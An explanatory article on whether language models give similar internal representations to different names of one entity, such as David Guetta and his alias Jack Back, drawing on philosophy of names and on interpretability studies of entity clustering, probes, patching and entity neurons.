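# Do language models represent different names of one entity alike, and does this let them relate texts to each other?

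## What would it mean for a language model to relate texts through names?

The French DJ David Guetta also releases music under the name Jack Back. Suppose a short biography uses only the name David Guetta and gives Paris as his birthplace, while a chart report uses only the name Jack Back and lists his single "(It Happens) Sometimes" as number one on Billboard's Dance Club Songs chart. Neither text mentions that the two are the same man. A reader who already knows this can combine the texts and conclude that the musician behind the single was born in Paris. Otherwise, the reader will think the texts are about two different musicians.

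Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text in which the same people, places and organisations appear under different names. Researchers can compare what a model computes internally for "David Guetta" with what it computes for his alias "Jack Back". Similar results would not by themselves show that the model has connected the texts containing those names, because that inference has several steps and any of them could fail.

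An *entity* is a particular person, place, organisation or work that texts refer to, such as David Guetta. A *mention* is one occurrence of an expression that refers to an entity, and its *surface form* is the exact string used. The *canonical name* is the one researchers treat as standard, usually the title of the entity's Wikipedia article, and any other name is an *alias*. *Cross-document coreference* occurs when mentions in different documents refer to the same entity. The Guetta example comes from *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026), in which one model gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ and Jack Back's as actor.

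### How a language model processes a text

A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the standard formula for the probability of a whole sequence of tokens:

P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = ∏ P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), with t running from 1 to T

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The program writes text by drawing a token from this distribution, appending it, and repeating the calculation. It probably receives "Jack Back" as two tokens that also occur in many sentences about other Jacks and about backs. It probably receives "David Guetta" as "David" plus one or two fragments, so nothing in the strings themselves shows that the two names are connected.

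The model turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each vector. In models that generate text, attention draws only on earlier tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is its *representation* at that layer, and it depends on context. In Schüle's example, "play" has one representation in "the children play" and another in "theatrical play". Similarly, the representation of "Back" after "Jack" can become different from that of "back" in "back door", and in later layers it may carry information about a musician.

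As Schüle points out, such a vector is informative only in relation to other vectors. A common way to compare two vectors, u and v, is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A cosine of 0.8 between "Back" and "Guetta" would mean little without the cosine for two unrelated musicians. *Clustering* is therefore the degree to which representations of mentions of one entity lie closer to each other than to those of other entities.

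During training, the model predicts each next token in a document, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, to make the correct token more probable next time. Developers often pack several short documents into one training sequence, but which ones end up together is mostly chance. The model may process the biography of Guetta and the chart report on Jack Back weeks apart. By the time it processes the chart report, the biography's text is gone, so the biography can affect that processing only through the changes it left in the parameters.

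After training, a user gives the model a *prompt*. The parameters no longer change, but attention gives the model direct access to every word in the prompt. If someone asks only where Jack Back was born, the answer has to come from the parameters. If they first paste in both texts, the model can find the answer there, provided it connects the two names.

### Four things that "relating texts" can mean

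The weakest reading is that the model has *similar representations* of the two names. A researcher runs the biography and the chart report through the model separately, records the vector at "Guetta" in the first and at "Back" in the second, and finds that these two vectors are closer together than the vectors of different musicians are. The model's output need not depend on this similarity.

A model shows *transfer* if it can use facts learned from texts with one name to answer questions that use the other. For example, it would answer "Paris" when asked for Jack Back's birthplace, even if every training text that mentions his birthplace uses the name David Guetta. Most people would want this from a system that had "read" both texts. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) takes a related approach to meaning in general, testing whether a model's answers stay consistent when a translation or paraphrase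 changes the wording but not what the words refer to.

*Linking within a prompt* means connecting two texts that the model processes together. The model might connect them through a shared clue, for example if both mention Guetta's 2018 album *7*, which includes a dozen Jack Back tracks. It could do the same for two invented musicians that its parameters hold no information about, so success is poor evidence that it had already made any such link in training.

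Finally, a model can demonstrate *stated identity* by answering yes when asked whether Jack Back and David Guetta are the same person. This may show only that the model learned one more fact. The training data may contain a sentence such as "Jack Back is an alias of David Guetta", and a model can reproduce that sentence without using it when asked for Jack Back's occupation.

The transfer test is also harder to interpret because the alias is public. Encyclopedia entries and music journalism state that Guetta is Jack Back, so training data drawn from a large part of the web probably includes documents that contain both names. If a model trained on that data answers "Paris" for Jack Back, it may have connected two texts that had no name in common, or it may have relied on a third text that already connected them. To find out which, researchers need to invent aliases or closely control the training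 data.

### What an ideal reader would do

Even a perfect reader who learned that Guetta is Jack Back would not treat the two names as the same from then on. Philosophers have worked on how two names for one object can differ in meaning since Gottlob Frege, a German logician, published an essay on sense and reference in 1892. In the standard example, "Hesperus" is an old name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and both are the planet Venus. As 1000-Word Philosophy's *Frege's Puzzle and the Meaning of Words* (2020) explains, "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, whereas "Hesperus is Phosphorus" looks like an empirical discovery. If the meaning of a name were simply the object it stands for, the two sentences would express the same thought. Frege's solution was to give each name both a *reference*, which is the object, and a *sense*, which is the way the name presents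 that object.

The University of Washington course notes *Frege* give a version with texts in place of planets. You read the philosophical works of Cicero and find them dull. Later you read the speeches of Tully, an old English name for Cicero, and admire them so much that you rank Tully far above Cicero. Then someone tells you that Cicero is Tully. You have learned a substantial fact about an author, and it changes what you can conclude from everything you read under either name.

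When two names refer to the same entity, most of what you can conclude comes from swapping one name for the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Problem* states the rule that from "t₁ is identical to t₂" and a sentence containing t₁, you can infer the same sentence with t₂ in its place. Istanbul is Constantinople, and Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, so Constantinople does too. The same rule lets you infer Jack Back's birthplace from David Guetta's. But the rule fails for sentences that are partly about the name itself. For example, "Jack Back" has eight letters, while "David Guetta" has eleven. Similarly, the painter Giorgione, whose name was Barbarelli, "is so-called because of his size", but that sentence becomes false if you replace "Giorgione" with "Barbarelli".

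It is harder to say whether names can be swapped in reports of belief. Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly, but most people would deny that she believes her colleague Clark Kent can fly, though he is Superman. Similarly, a fan may believe that Jack Back made "(It Happens) Sometimes" without believing that David Guetta did. Philosophers still disagree about whether swapping the names really makes a true report false or only seems to, but either way, a reader who treated the two reports as interchangeable would misunderstand the fan.

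Such sentences matter for a language model because it learns by predicting words. After "He released the single under the name", the next word should be "Jack", not "David". A model that represented the two names identically at every layer would have to make the same predictions after both. This would cause errors, because texts about Jack Back focus on club tracks, while texts about David Guetta cover his whole career. So even a model that handles the alias very well should keep some distance between the two representations. Schüle's comparison with Frege also suggests this, since he argues that a language model's vectors resemble senses more than references, and on Frege's account one object can have several senses.

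The *mental file* is one explanation from the philosophy of mind of how an ideal reader could hold two names apart and still bring together what it knows under each. A mental file is a store of information that a thinker treats as concerning one object. Clarke (2022), in *Mental Filing Systems*, describes the image as a way to capture some plain facts about thinking, including that people attribute many properties to one object and somehow keep track of its being one. Recanati, in *Mental Files and Identity*, considers a thinker with two files for one man. Suppose I know that Cicero is bald and that Tully is well-read, but not that they are the same man. I cannot infer that some bald man is well-read, because the two facts are in different files and this kind of inference works only within a file. Once I accept that Cicero is Tully, I *link* the files, and information can pass between them.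 In an interview with Belleri and Palmira (2014), *Conversation with François Recanati*, Recanati describes this step as learning that two of one's files refer to one object.

Merging, unlike linking, turns two files into one. Recanati argues against merging automatically because a thinker may not be certain that both files are about the same object, and a link is easier to undo. In his lecture *Linking or merging?*, he notes that theorists who treat files as ways of presenting an object no longer require two files for one object to merge. He makes an exception for the lasting, general-purpose files that go with proper names, which he calls encyclopedia entries. On his view, each object should have only one such entry, so a thinker with separate entries for Guetta and Jack Back is making a mistake. A single entry can still include which records came out under which name, so it need not make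 the names interchangeable.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply the idea to artificial neural networks. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary system that rates a loan applicant named Lucie, and they propose treating the information it receives about her as a file. Following the philosopher Gareth Evans, they hold that a file is about the object that is the dominant causal source of its information, whether or not that information describes the object correctly. On this view, a model's "Jack Back" file could contain the false entry "actor" and still be about Guetta, as long as most of what matters in it comes from him.

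This is a reasonable account of reference, but it doesn't settle whether a model connects two names for the same entity. By the causal test, both names could refer to Guetta in a model that had never connected them, just as "Cicero" and "Tully" referred to one man for the reader who ranked Tully higher. Cappelen and Dever also warn that mental files are a metaphor, and the same is true of files in a neural network. The closest equivalent of merging in a network would be one representation that both names lead to, while the closest equivalent of linking would be two separate representations and an association in the parameters that leads from one to the other.

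### The argument from similar representations

The case for saying that a language model relates texts through its representations of names depends on the merging picture. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The names of one entity cluster.
2. They cluster because they name one entity, and not only because the texts around them have similar topics.
3. The model uses the shared representation when it produces its output.
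4. What the model learns under one name becomes attached to that shared representation.

So the model relates the texts: what it learned from the chart report about Jack Back is now available under "David Guetta".

Premise 1 is a claim about distances, which researchers can measure directly in any model whose internals they can inspect. They need many mentions of many entities, from texts that the model processes separately. If two texts were in the same prompt, attention could create the similarity by copying information from one name to the other.

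Testing premise 2 requires controls for topic. Both Guetta texts are about dance music, and so are texts about Martin Solveig, another French DJ. If the vectors for "Jack Back" lie as close to those for "Martin Solveig" as to those for "David Guetta", then topic alone explains the clustering. Researchers can also put all three names into the same bland sentence to rule out effects of the surrounding text. But if a name has appeared mostly in texts about dance music, its vectors will still reflect that topic, even in a bland sentence. The comparison with entities of the same kind therefore matters more than the choice of sentence.

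Measurement alone cannot establish premise 3. A common tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read some property, such as which entity a name refers to, from a model's representations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model's later layers might not use it. To test whether they do, researchers can intervene, for instance by *patching*, which means copying a representation from one run of the model into another and observing the output. Suppose the model completes "Jack Back was born in the city of" with "London", but switches to "Paris" when the vector for his name is replaced by one recorded at "David Guetta". This shows that the answer depends on that vector, but not that it depends on the part common to both names, because the copied vector also contains whatever is specific to "David Guetta". A more precise experiment would move or erase only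 the common part.

Premise 4 is about learning, and the first three could all be true of a finished model even if it were false. One simple reason to find it plausible comes from how a single layer learns. If the layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of parameters W, one step of ordinary training on x changes W by −ηδxᵀ, where δ is the direction of the error and η is the step size. This changes the layer's output for another input x′ by −ηδ(x·x′). If x stands for "Jack Back" and x′ for "David Guetta", and the two vectors have the same length and a cosine of 0.8, then four fifths of the change in the output for "Jack Back" carries over to the output for "David Guetta".

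The arithmetic depends only on how similar two vectors are, whatever the reason for the similarity. If "Martin Solveig" has a cosine of 0.7 with "Jack Back", seven tenths of the change applies to Solveig's name too, and the model starts to treat Jack Back's hit as his. Further training has to correct this by making the response depend on the features that differ between the names. The same correction could stop the model from applying the new fact to Guetta. This calculation also covers only one layer and one training step, while real models have many of both, so it is only a reason to run the experiment. The experiment uses *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model on a small set of texts. Researchers teach the model something new under one name only, say that Jack Back keeps bees, and then ask it about David Guetta, with Martin Solveig as the control.

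Even if the model does apply the information about bees to Guetta and not to Solveig, the shared representation may not be the reason. On the linking picture, a model could store "Jack Back is David Guetta" as a fact and get from one name to the other in two steps when a question requires it, even if its representations of the two names aren't very similar. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that transfer depends on the similarity, for example by showing that it fails when they remove what the two representations have in common and leave the rest of the model intact.

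## Do different names for one entity get similar representations?

Researchers can test premise 1, that the names of one entity cluster, without changing a model or training it further. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test so far. It ran about 160,000 English sentences from Wikipedia through five language models, recorded the vector each model computed for a name in each sentence, and measured how well those vectors grouped by entity. In the four larger models, the vectors grouped fairly well in early layers and less well in later ones. The grouping was much poorer when an entity's names had little in common, as with "David Guetta" and "Jack Back".

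Some earlier systems were designed to produce such groups. Ling, FitzGerald and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Cross-Context Entity Representations from Text*, trained a system called RELIC, which stores one vector for each of about 5 million Wikipedia entities and learns to match it with sentences that mention the entity. Wikipedia's hyperlinks identified the entity in each sentence, so human editors had already decided which names go together. An ordinary language model gets no such labels, so any clustering by entity is a by-product of predicting text. Sakata, Yokoi and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric Locality of Entity Embeddings in Masked Language Models*, looked for clusters in models that fill in blanks using the words on both sides, before turning to models that generate text.

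### Ambiguity and variability

Sakata and colleagues distinguish two problems that arise because names and entities don't match one to one. *Ambiguity* means that one name can refer to several entities, as "Georgia" can refer to a country or a US state. *Variability* means that one entity has several names, such as "Māori All Blacks" and "NZ Maori" for the same New Zealand rugby team.

Guetta's two names are an example of variability, where one entity has several names. Ambiguity, where several entities share a name, also matters because a model that related texts only by matching strings would mix facts about the country with facts about the state.

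To say how ambiguous a surface form is, Sakata and colleagues use entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the surface form's mentions that refer to entity i. In their data, "Ohio" refers to the state 198 times and to the Ohio River 12 times, which gives an entropy of about 0.22 using natural logarithms. "Oxford" refers to the city 26 times, to the university 13 times, and to a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency 6 times each, which gives an entropy of about 1.20. A surface form that always refers to the same entity has an entropy of 0, and the ambiguity test excludes such forms.

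Their measure of variability starts from the Levenshtein distance L, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. They divide it by the length of the longer string and average over all pairs of surface forms that an entity has:

D = 2 / (|M|(|M| − 1)) · Σ L(mᵢ, mⱼ) / max(|mᵢ|, |mⱼ|), summed over all pairs i < j

M is the set of the entity's surface forms, and |M| is the number of forms. Turning "Obama" into "Barack Obama" takes seven insertions (six letters and a space), and the longer string has twelve characters. If the entity has only these two surface forms, D = 7/12, or about 0.58. Adding "President Obama" creates two more pairs, with values of 10/15 and 9/15, which raises the average, D, to about 0.62.

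For "David Guetta" and "Jack Back", the distance is 10 and the longer string has 12 characters, so D is about 0.83, close to the maximum of 1.

### How to score a cluster

Many studies of representations compare degrees of similarity, for example whether the vectors for color words are arranged like the colors themselves. Identity isn't a matter of degree. San Diego and San Francisco are very similar, but swapping one for the other turns a true sentence into a false one. Sakata and colleagues therefore wanted a score that depends on whether two mentions refer to the same entity, and they adapted one from research on clustering. The calculation has three steps:

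1. For each entity, average the vectors of all its mentions. This average is the entity's centroid.
2. Assign every vector in the data to the nearest centroid. The vectors assigned to an entity's centroid form its *cluster*.
3. Compare this cluster with the entity's *class*, which contains the vectors of all mentions that really refer to it.

A cluster can be larger or smaller than the class, depending on how many vectors lie closest to its centroid.

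*Purity* (P) is the share of a cluster that belongs to the entity most common in it. *Inverse purity* (I) is the share of an entity's class that falls in its own cluster. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PI / (P + I), which is low if either is low.

In an invented example, each vector is a single number, so mentions are points on a line. Three mentions of David Guetta use the name "David Guetta" and lie at 0, 1 and 1, while a fourth uses "Jack Back" and lies at 6. Four mentions of Martin Solveig, the other French DJ, lie at 5, 7, 8 and 8. Guetta's centroid is 2 and Solveig's is 7, so the border between their clusters is at 4.5, and the "Jack Back" mention falls on Solveig's side.

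Guetta's cluster contains three vectors, all of them his, so its purity is 1. But he has four mentions, so its inverse purity is 3/4 and its F1 is about 0.86. Solveig's cluster contains all four of his vectors and one other, so its purity is 4/5, its inverse purity is 1, and its F1 is about 0.89. To score a whole dataset, Sakata and colleagues average purity over clusters and inverse purity over classes, weighting each by its size. In this example both averages are 7/8, so the overall F1 is also 7/8.

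Guetta's F1 is 0.86 even though the invented model groups his alias with another man, because the score counts mentions and only one of his four mentions uses the alias. F1 can therefore be high when a model fails completely on a rare name.

### Setting up the test

The sentences come from ZELDA, a collection of Wikipedia text in which each mention is labeled with its entity. Sakata and colleagues dropped sentences of more than 500 tokens and entities with fewer than five examples, since an average over so few vectors would be unreliable. That left 7,877 entities, 24,289 surface forms and 164,516 sentences, or about 21 sentences per entity. The ambiguity test uses a subset with 602 surface forms, 1,386 entities and 30,082 sentences.

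The five models were GPT-2, Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. All are small by current standards, and GPT-2 dates from 2019.

Attention in these models draws only on earlier tokens, so a name's vector can't reflect the words after it. To get around this, Sakata and colleagues gave each model the sentence twice in a row and took the vector from the second copy, where attention can reach the whole first copy. This makes the test easier for the models than ordinary reading, where a name often comes before the words that identify its bearer. They used the vector of the name's last token because earlier research had found that information about an entity collects there. Averaging over all the name's tokens gave nearly the same trends.

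#### Why 20 dimensions

The score is unreliable for vectors with as many components as Llama-2 7B's, which have 4,096. When Sakata and colleagues gave every mention its own random vector of that size, F1 was 0.99, higher than the 0.93 of the real Llama-2 vectors.

This happens because each vector helps determine its own entity's centroid. For random vectors with d independent components of variance 1, and entities with n mentions each, the expected squared distance from a vector to its own centroid is d(1 − 1/n), and to another entity's centroid it is d(1 + 1/n). With five mentions, these are 0.8d and 1.2d. The gap grows in proportion to d, but chance fluctuations grow only with the square root of d. With thousands of dimensions, a random vector is therefore almost always closest to its own entity's centroid, even though it contains no information about the entity. In 20 dimensions, the gap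 is too small relative to the fluctuations, and random vectors score 0.01.

Sakata and colleagues therefore used linear discriminant analysis to reduce the models' vectors to 20 dimensions, beyond which each extra dimension added less than 0.005 to F1. This method uses the entity labels to find the directions in which entities differ most compared with the spread within each entity. Llama-2 7B still scored about 0.9, so a small part of each vector is enough to tell most entities apart. But the scores measure only that part, which the researchers chose using the labels, and don't show that two names of one entity have similar full vectors.

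#### The baselines

Sakata and colleagues compared the models with three simpler sources of vectors. The first is the baseline just described, which uses a new random vector for every mention. The second gives each surface form one fixed random vector, so every mention of "Obama" has the same vector, which is unrelated to the one for "Barack Obama". The third is FastText, which provides ready-made word vectors that don't depend on the surrounding sentence. For a name of several words, they averaged the word vectors, so the vector for "Barack Obama" is partly made from the vector for "Obama".

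FastText is a strong competitor. On the whole dataset in 20 dimensions, it scores 0.85, the same as GPT-2, and the larger models score only 0.90 or 0.91. Wikipedia mostly calls each thing by a few similar names, and most names refer to one thing, so a method can score well using only the name and not the sentence around it. The results for hard names are therefore the ones that matter.

### What the models' vectors look like

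Sakata and colleagues sorted their data by ambiguity or variability, averaged F1 at each level of difficulty, and took the area under the resulting curve (AUC). The AUC is roughly an average F1 that counts hard names as much as easy ones. The ambiguity and variability scores aren't comparable, because the first test groups the data by surface form and the second by entity.

| | Ambiguity, best layer | Variability, best layer | Variability, last layer |
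|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.801 | 0.663 | 0.645 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.877 | 0.818 | 0.635 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.888 | 0.839 | 0.655 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.878 | 0.833 | 0.665 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.886 | 0.826 | 0.662 |
| FastText | 0.352 | 0.611 | – |
| Random vector per surface form | 0.375 | 0.413 | – |
| Random vector per mention | 0.666 | 0.003 | – |

On ambiguity, all five models beat every baseline. Llama-2 7B scores 0.38 at layer 0, before any attention, where every "Georgia" has the same vector. This is almost exactly the score of one random vector per surface form. The score rises to 0.81 after one layer and 0.87 by layer 8, where a plot of the vectors shows the country and the state in separate groups. But random vectors for each mention reach 0.67, so the margin over the baselines is smaller than it first appears. Sakata and colleagues call that 0.67 coincidental. These random vectors differ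 between the two Georgias only because they differ between any two mentions.

The variability results are more direct evidence on premise 1. Llama-2 7B's score rises from 0.29 in layer 0 to 0.82 in layers 7 and 8, and the other three large models reach similar peaks between layers 4 and 6. FastText scores 0.61, so these models add a good deal to what the strings alone provide. GPT-2's best score is 0.66, so it adds very little.

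After the peak, the scores fall steadily. By the last layer, Llama-2 7B is down to 0.64, and all four large models are only slightly above FastText. The ambiguity scores don't fall in this way, and Llama-2 7B scores 0.87 in layer 8 and 0.88 in layer 32. Sakata and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word interferes with grouping by entity. That would explain both patterns. The two Georgias call for different continuations, so keeping them apart helps prediction right up to the output. "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" also call for somewhat different continuations, so late layers that prepare a prediction would move them apart again.

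A lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a worse representation. Sakata and colleagues point out that a model would get a perfect score on their own metric if it mapped all mentions of an entity to exactly the same vector, and they doubt that this would be desirable.

#### Names with little in common

In every model, F1 dropped noticeably once the variability between an entity's names passed 0.8. For example, the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia is also known as Taugrés. Turning one name into the other takes 12 edits, and the longer name has 14 characters, so the variability is 12/14, or about 0.86. Llama-2 7B scored an F1 of 0.5 for the team.

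This drop matters more than the averages for judging whether a model relates texts. A model needs little knowledge to represent "Obama" and "Barack Obama" similarly, because both end in the same token and the researchers took their vectors from that token. "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés" share almost no text, so their similarity has to come from the surrounding sentences or from something the model learned about the team in training. "David Guetta" and "Jack Back", at 0.83, are another such pair.

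It isn't clear how much of the drop is due to the difference between the strings. Names that look nothing like an entity's usual name are often old, local or rarely used, so fewer training texts contain them. Sorting names by both edit distance and frequency in the training data would help separate the two explanations.

The choice of entities also affects the scores. Sakata and colleagues note that their method can detect that a model confuses Barack Obama with Michelle Obama only if both are in the data. The test has 7,877 entities, so it leaves out many musicians, clubs and towns that a model might confuse with those in the data. With a larger set, each vector could be matched to more wrong centroids, and scores would probably go down.

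#### Probes and comparisons between models

Sakata and colleagues also checked the clusters by training linear probes (single-layer classifiers) to identify the entity from a mention's 20-dimensional vector. They trained the probes on 80% of the mentions and tested them on the other 20%, where F1 reached about 0.9. Both the probe and cluster scores peaked about a fifth of the way through the network, which is layers 6 to 8 in Llama-2 7B.

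A linear probe can identify an entity even when the vectors for its names are far apart, because it divides the space into one region per entity, and a region can be long. But the regions are convex, so if the probe assigns the vectors for "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés" to the same team, it also assigns every point on the straight line between them to that team, and other entities can't lie in between. A high probe score is therefore weaker evidence of similar representations than tight clusters are, though it does rule out that an entity's names are completely scattered among those of other entities. As with F1, most of the score comes from common names.

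Another check, the adjusted Rand index, corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. It ranked the models in much the same way.

Sakata and colleagues also compared the models with each other. For 100,000 mentions, they computed the distance between every pair of vectors in each model, then measured how similarly the models ordered these distances. Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral agreed more closely with one another than with GPT-2, and any two language models agreed more closely than any of them did with the baseline of static word vectors. The researchers relate this to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that capable models converge on the same representation of the world because there is only one world to represent. A less ambitious explanation is that the models have similar architectures and learned from similar web text. The agreement is consistent with both explanations.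 It also doesn't show that the models represent different names of one entity alike, since they could all represent the same two names differently.

### Does the clustering affect what a model writes?

Sakata and colleagues ran two experiments that bear on premise 3, that the model uses the shared representation.

In the first, they gave Llama-2 7B unfinished sentences about when an organization was founded or where it is headquartered, using each of the organization's names in turn. They chose 20 organizations with similar names (variability up to 0.3) and 20 with dissimilar ones (0.7 or more). For each organization, they calculated how often the model gave its most frequent answer. The average was 71% for the organizations with similar names and 39% for the others.

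When the model gave different answers for two names of one entity, the answers were often close. It completed the sentence about "Red Crescent Society" with 1934 and the one about "Red Crescent" with 1919. For "Holy Cross Brothers" it gave 1847, and for "Brothers of Holy Cross" 1845. Apparently both names led to the right period even when the years differed. This is about what partly overlapping representations should produce, since identical vectors would have produced identical answers and unrelated ones random years. The answers could also be close because the name alone suggests a type of organization and a rough date.

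Sakata and colleagues take the difference between 71% and 39% as evidence that poorly grouped representations cause inconsistent answers. The experiment can't establish this, because they sorted the organizations by the spelling of their names and not by how well their vectors clustered. Dissimilar names may also be rarer, and a model that has seen few texts about "Taugrés" would give worse answers about it however its vectors cluster. A model can also be consistent without being accurate, since one that gives the same wrong year for every name scores 100%.

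In the second experiment, Sakata and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into a different prompt so that the model puts the vector's content into words. They asked Llama-2 13B whether "X" refers to, say, San Diego or San Francisco, and replaced the vector at "X" with one recorded at the same layer, at a mention of San Diego in an ordinary sentence. Ten worked examples in the prompt got the model to answer with only "A" or "B".

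The wrong option was always the entity whose vectors were nearest to the correct entity's, such as Nissan for the car maker Tesla. This makes the test suitably hard, because the model would have to guess if a vector encoded only "car maker".

Without patching, the model was right about half the time, as expected for a question about a meaningless "X". Patching in vectors from early layers raised accuracy to about 74%, and layer 4 worked best. So later layers can use the information in these vectors to pick out an entity, which a probe can't show.

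Entities with better-separated vectors also tended to have higher accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.18, which means that about 3% of the variation in accuracy (0.18 squared) is linked to separation. We would expect a much stronger correlation if the model used these clusters to identify entities. The weak correlation suggests that the separation score misses much of what the model uses, or that the model uses something other than the clusters.

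One possibility is that a vector recorded at the words "San Diego" contains enough of that string for the model to match it with the option "San Diego", without using any information about the city. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) found that whole names of several tokens can be regenerated from a model's hidden states, even names that were absent from its training data. A stricter version of the patching test would use only aliases, for instance by inserting a vector from "Taugrés" and offering "Saski Baskonia" as the right answer. The published accuracy combines alias cases with the many in which the mention and the right answer share a string.

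### Evidence from newer models

Two papers from 2026 look for shared representations of names in newer models. Both find the strongest signs of entity identity in early layers, though neither repeats the experiment.

Knowledge graphs are databases of entities and the relations between them, and two graphs often list the same person or place under different names. *IRIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) matches such records by running each one through a language model separately and comparing the resulting vectors by cosine similarity. Liu and colleagues don't train the model or tell it which records match. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on four collections of records, and added Qwen 3.5 4B in further tests.

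The correct match ranked first for 98% to 100% of entities, depending on the collection. The best layers were 1 to 4 in Llama 3.1 and 2 to 5 in Qwen 2.5. Labels were not used to choose directions in the vector space, so similarity between records doesn't depend on the kind of reduction that Sakata and colleagues used.

But these vectors represent much more than names. The prompt lists the entity's type, properties and relations, and the model first predicts the entity's full English name. Liu and colleagues then combine vectors from the available names and the type. Two records that list the same employer, country and office would have similar vectors even if neither name appeared in the model's training data. Leaving out the predicted name lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, so most of the match must come from the rest of the record, including the names already in it. The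 result shows that a model can produce similar vectors for two descriptions of one entity, which is easier than producing them for two bare names.

Results also differ on how the grouping changes with depth. On one collection, Llama 3.1's representations matched 98% of entities to the right partner in layers 1 to 4, only 75% in layers 12 to 14, and 97% in the last three layers. Sakata and colleagues saw no such dip in Llama-3. Perhaps the middle layers still encode the entity's identity in directions that discriminant analysis can pick out, while the plain cosine mostly reflects something else. If so, whether two names count as similar in those layers depends on the measure used.

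Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, look at single neurons instead of whole vectors. A neuron is one unit in the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately. They gave seven models short phrases about 200 well-known entities, such as "The origin of Donald Trump", and searched for the neuron that responded most strongly and steadily to each name. In Qwen2.5-7B, this neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities.

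Yona and colleagues then changed the names. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron in layer 2. Most variants of "FBI" led to a second neuron, and most versions of "Paris" in several languages led to a third. This is encouraging evidence for premise 1, because an acronym and its full name share few characters. But they show it for only a few famous entities, and similar tests gave less consistent results in other model families, including Llama and Mistral.

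The neurons clearly affect the output, unlike distances between vectors. When Yona and colleagues multiplied the activity of Obama's neuron by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 entities, suppressing the entity's neuron had a comparable effect on recall of facts about that entity alone. They also replaced names in questions with "X" and switched on the original entity's neuron at that position. For questions the model could originally answer, a correct answer was among its five most probable next tokens 63% of the time, compared with 2% when they used another entity's neuron.

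These interventions don't show that the neuron stands for an entity across all its names. In the list of neurons, some different entities share one. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same neuron in layer 2, and suppressing it passed the test for both. Troy and Helen of Troy also share a neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan. In each pair, the longer name ends with the shorter one, which suggests that at least some of the neurons respond to a word rather than to what it refers to.

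## How does a name turn into an entity inside the network?

A model turns a name such as "Jack Back" into an entity in stages. It combines the name's tokens at the last token, "Back", and adds facts about the entity there. Later layers predict the next word.

Each layer changes a token's vector by addition. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write this as

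x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x(i, ℓ) is the vector of token i after layer ℓ, and a(i, ℓ) is what attention brings in from other tokens. The last term, m(i, ℓ), comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately. Only attention can move information from "Jack" to "Back". The MLP can add associations learned in training, but only based on what is already in the vector.

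### Combining the tokens

Researchers call the joining of tokens into larger units *detokenization*. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to 2022, when a team found neurons that responded to "Libertarian", which their model received as two tokens, "Libert" and "arian".

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out the steps by splitting words that Llama-2 7B normally receives as one token. They compared the late-layer vector at the end of the split word with the vector for the intact word. The two vectors were close for "poor", split into "po" and "or" (cosine 0.91), but much less so for "error", split into "err" and "or" (0.48).

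Busigin and Pinter then patched parts of successful runs into failed ones. When two words differed only in their first token, patching the output of one early attention layer closed 53% of the gap. When the words differed only in their second token, patching the attention output did almost nothing, but patching the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. So attention brings a signal about the earlier token, and the MLP combines it with the token already there. They found this split between attention and the MLP in all twelve models they tested. Longer words took more layers, but even six-token words were mostly complete by layer 6 of Llama-2's 32.

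Names may be harder for a model to join. Busigin and Pinter couldn't test proper names that always take several tokens, because no single-token version exists for comparison. In one of their controls, the attention patch closed only 6% of the gap for phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", which need no joining, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. A model that has rarely seen "Jack Back" as a name might process it more like a phrase, because both parts are ordinary words.

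The evidence is more direct for familiar names. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that the last tokens of multi-token words and named entities lose information about the individual tokens in early layers, as if a single unit had replaced the parts. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) could usually recover a whole word from its last token after three to five layers, but 23% of multi-token words never became recoverable.

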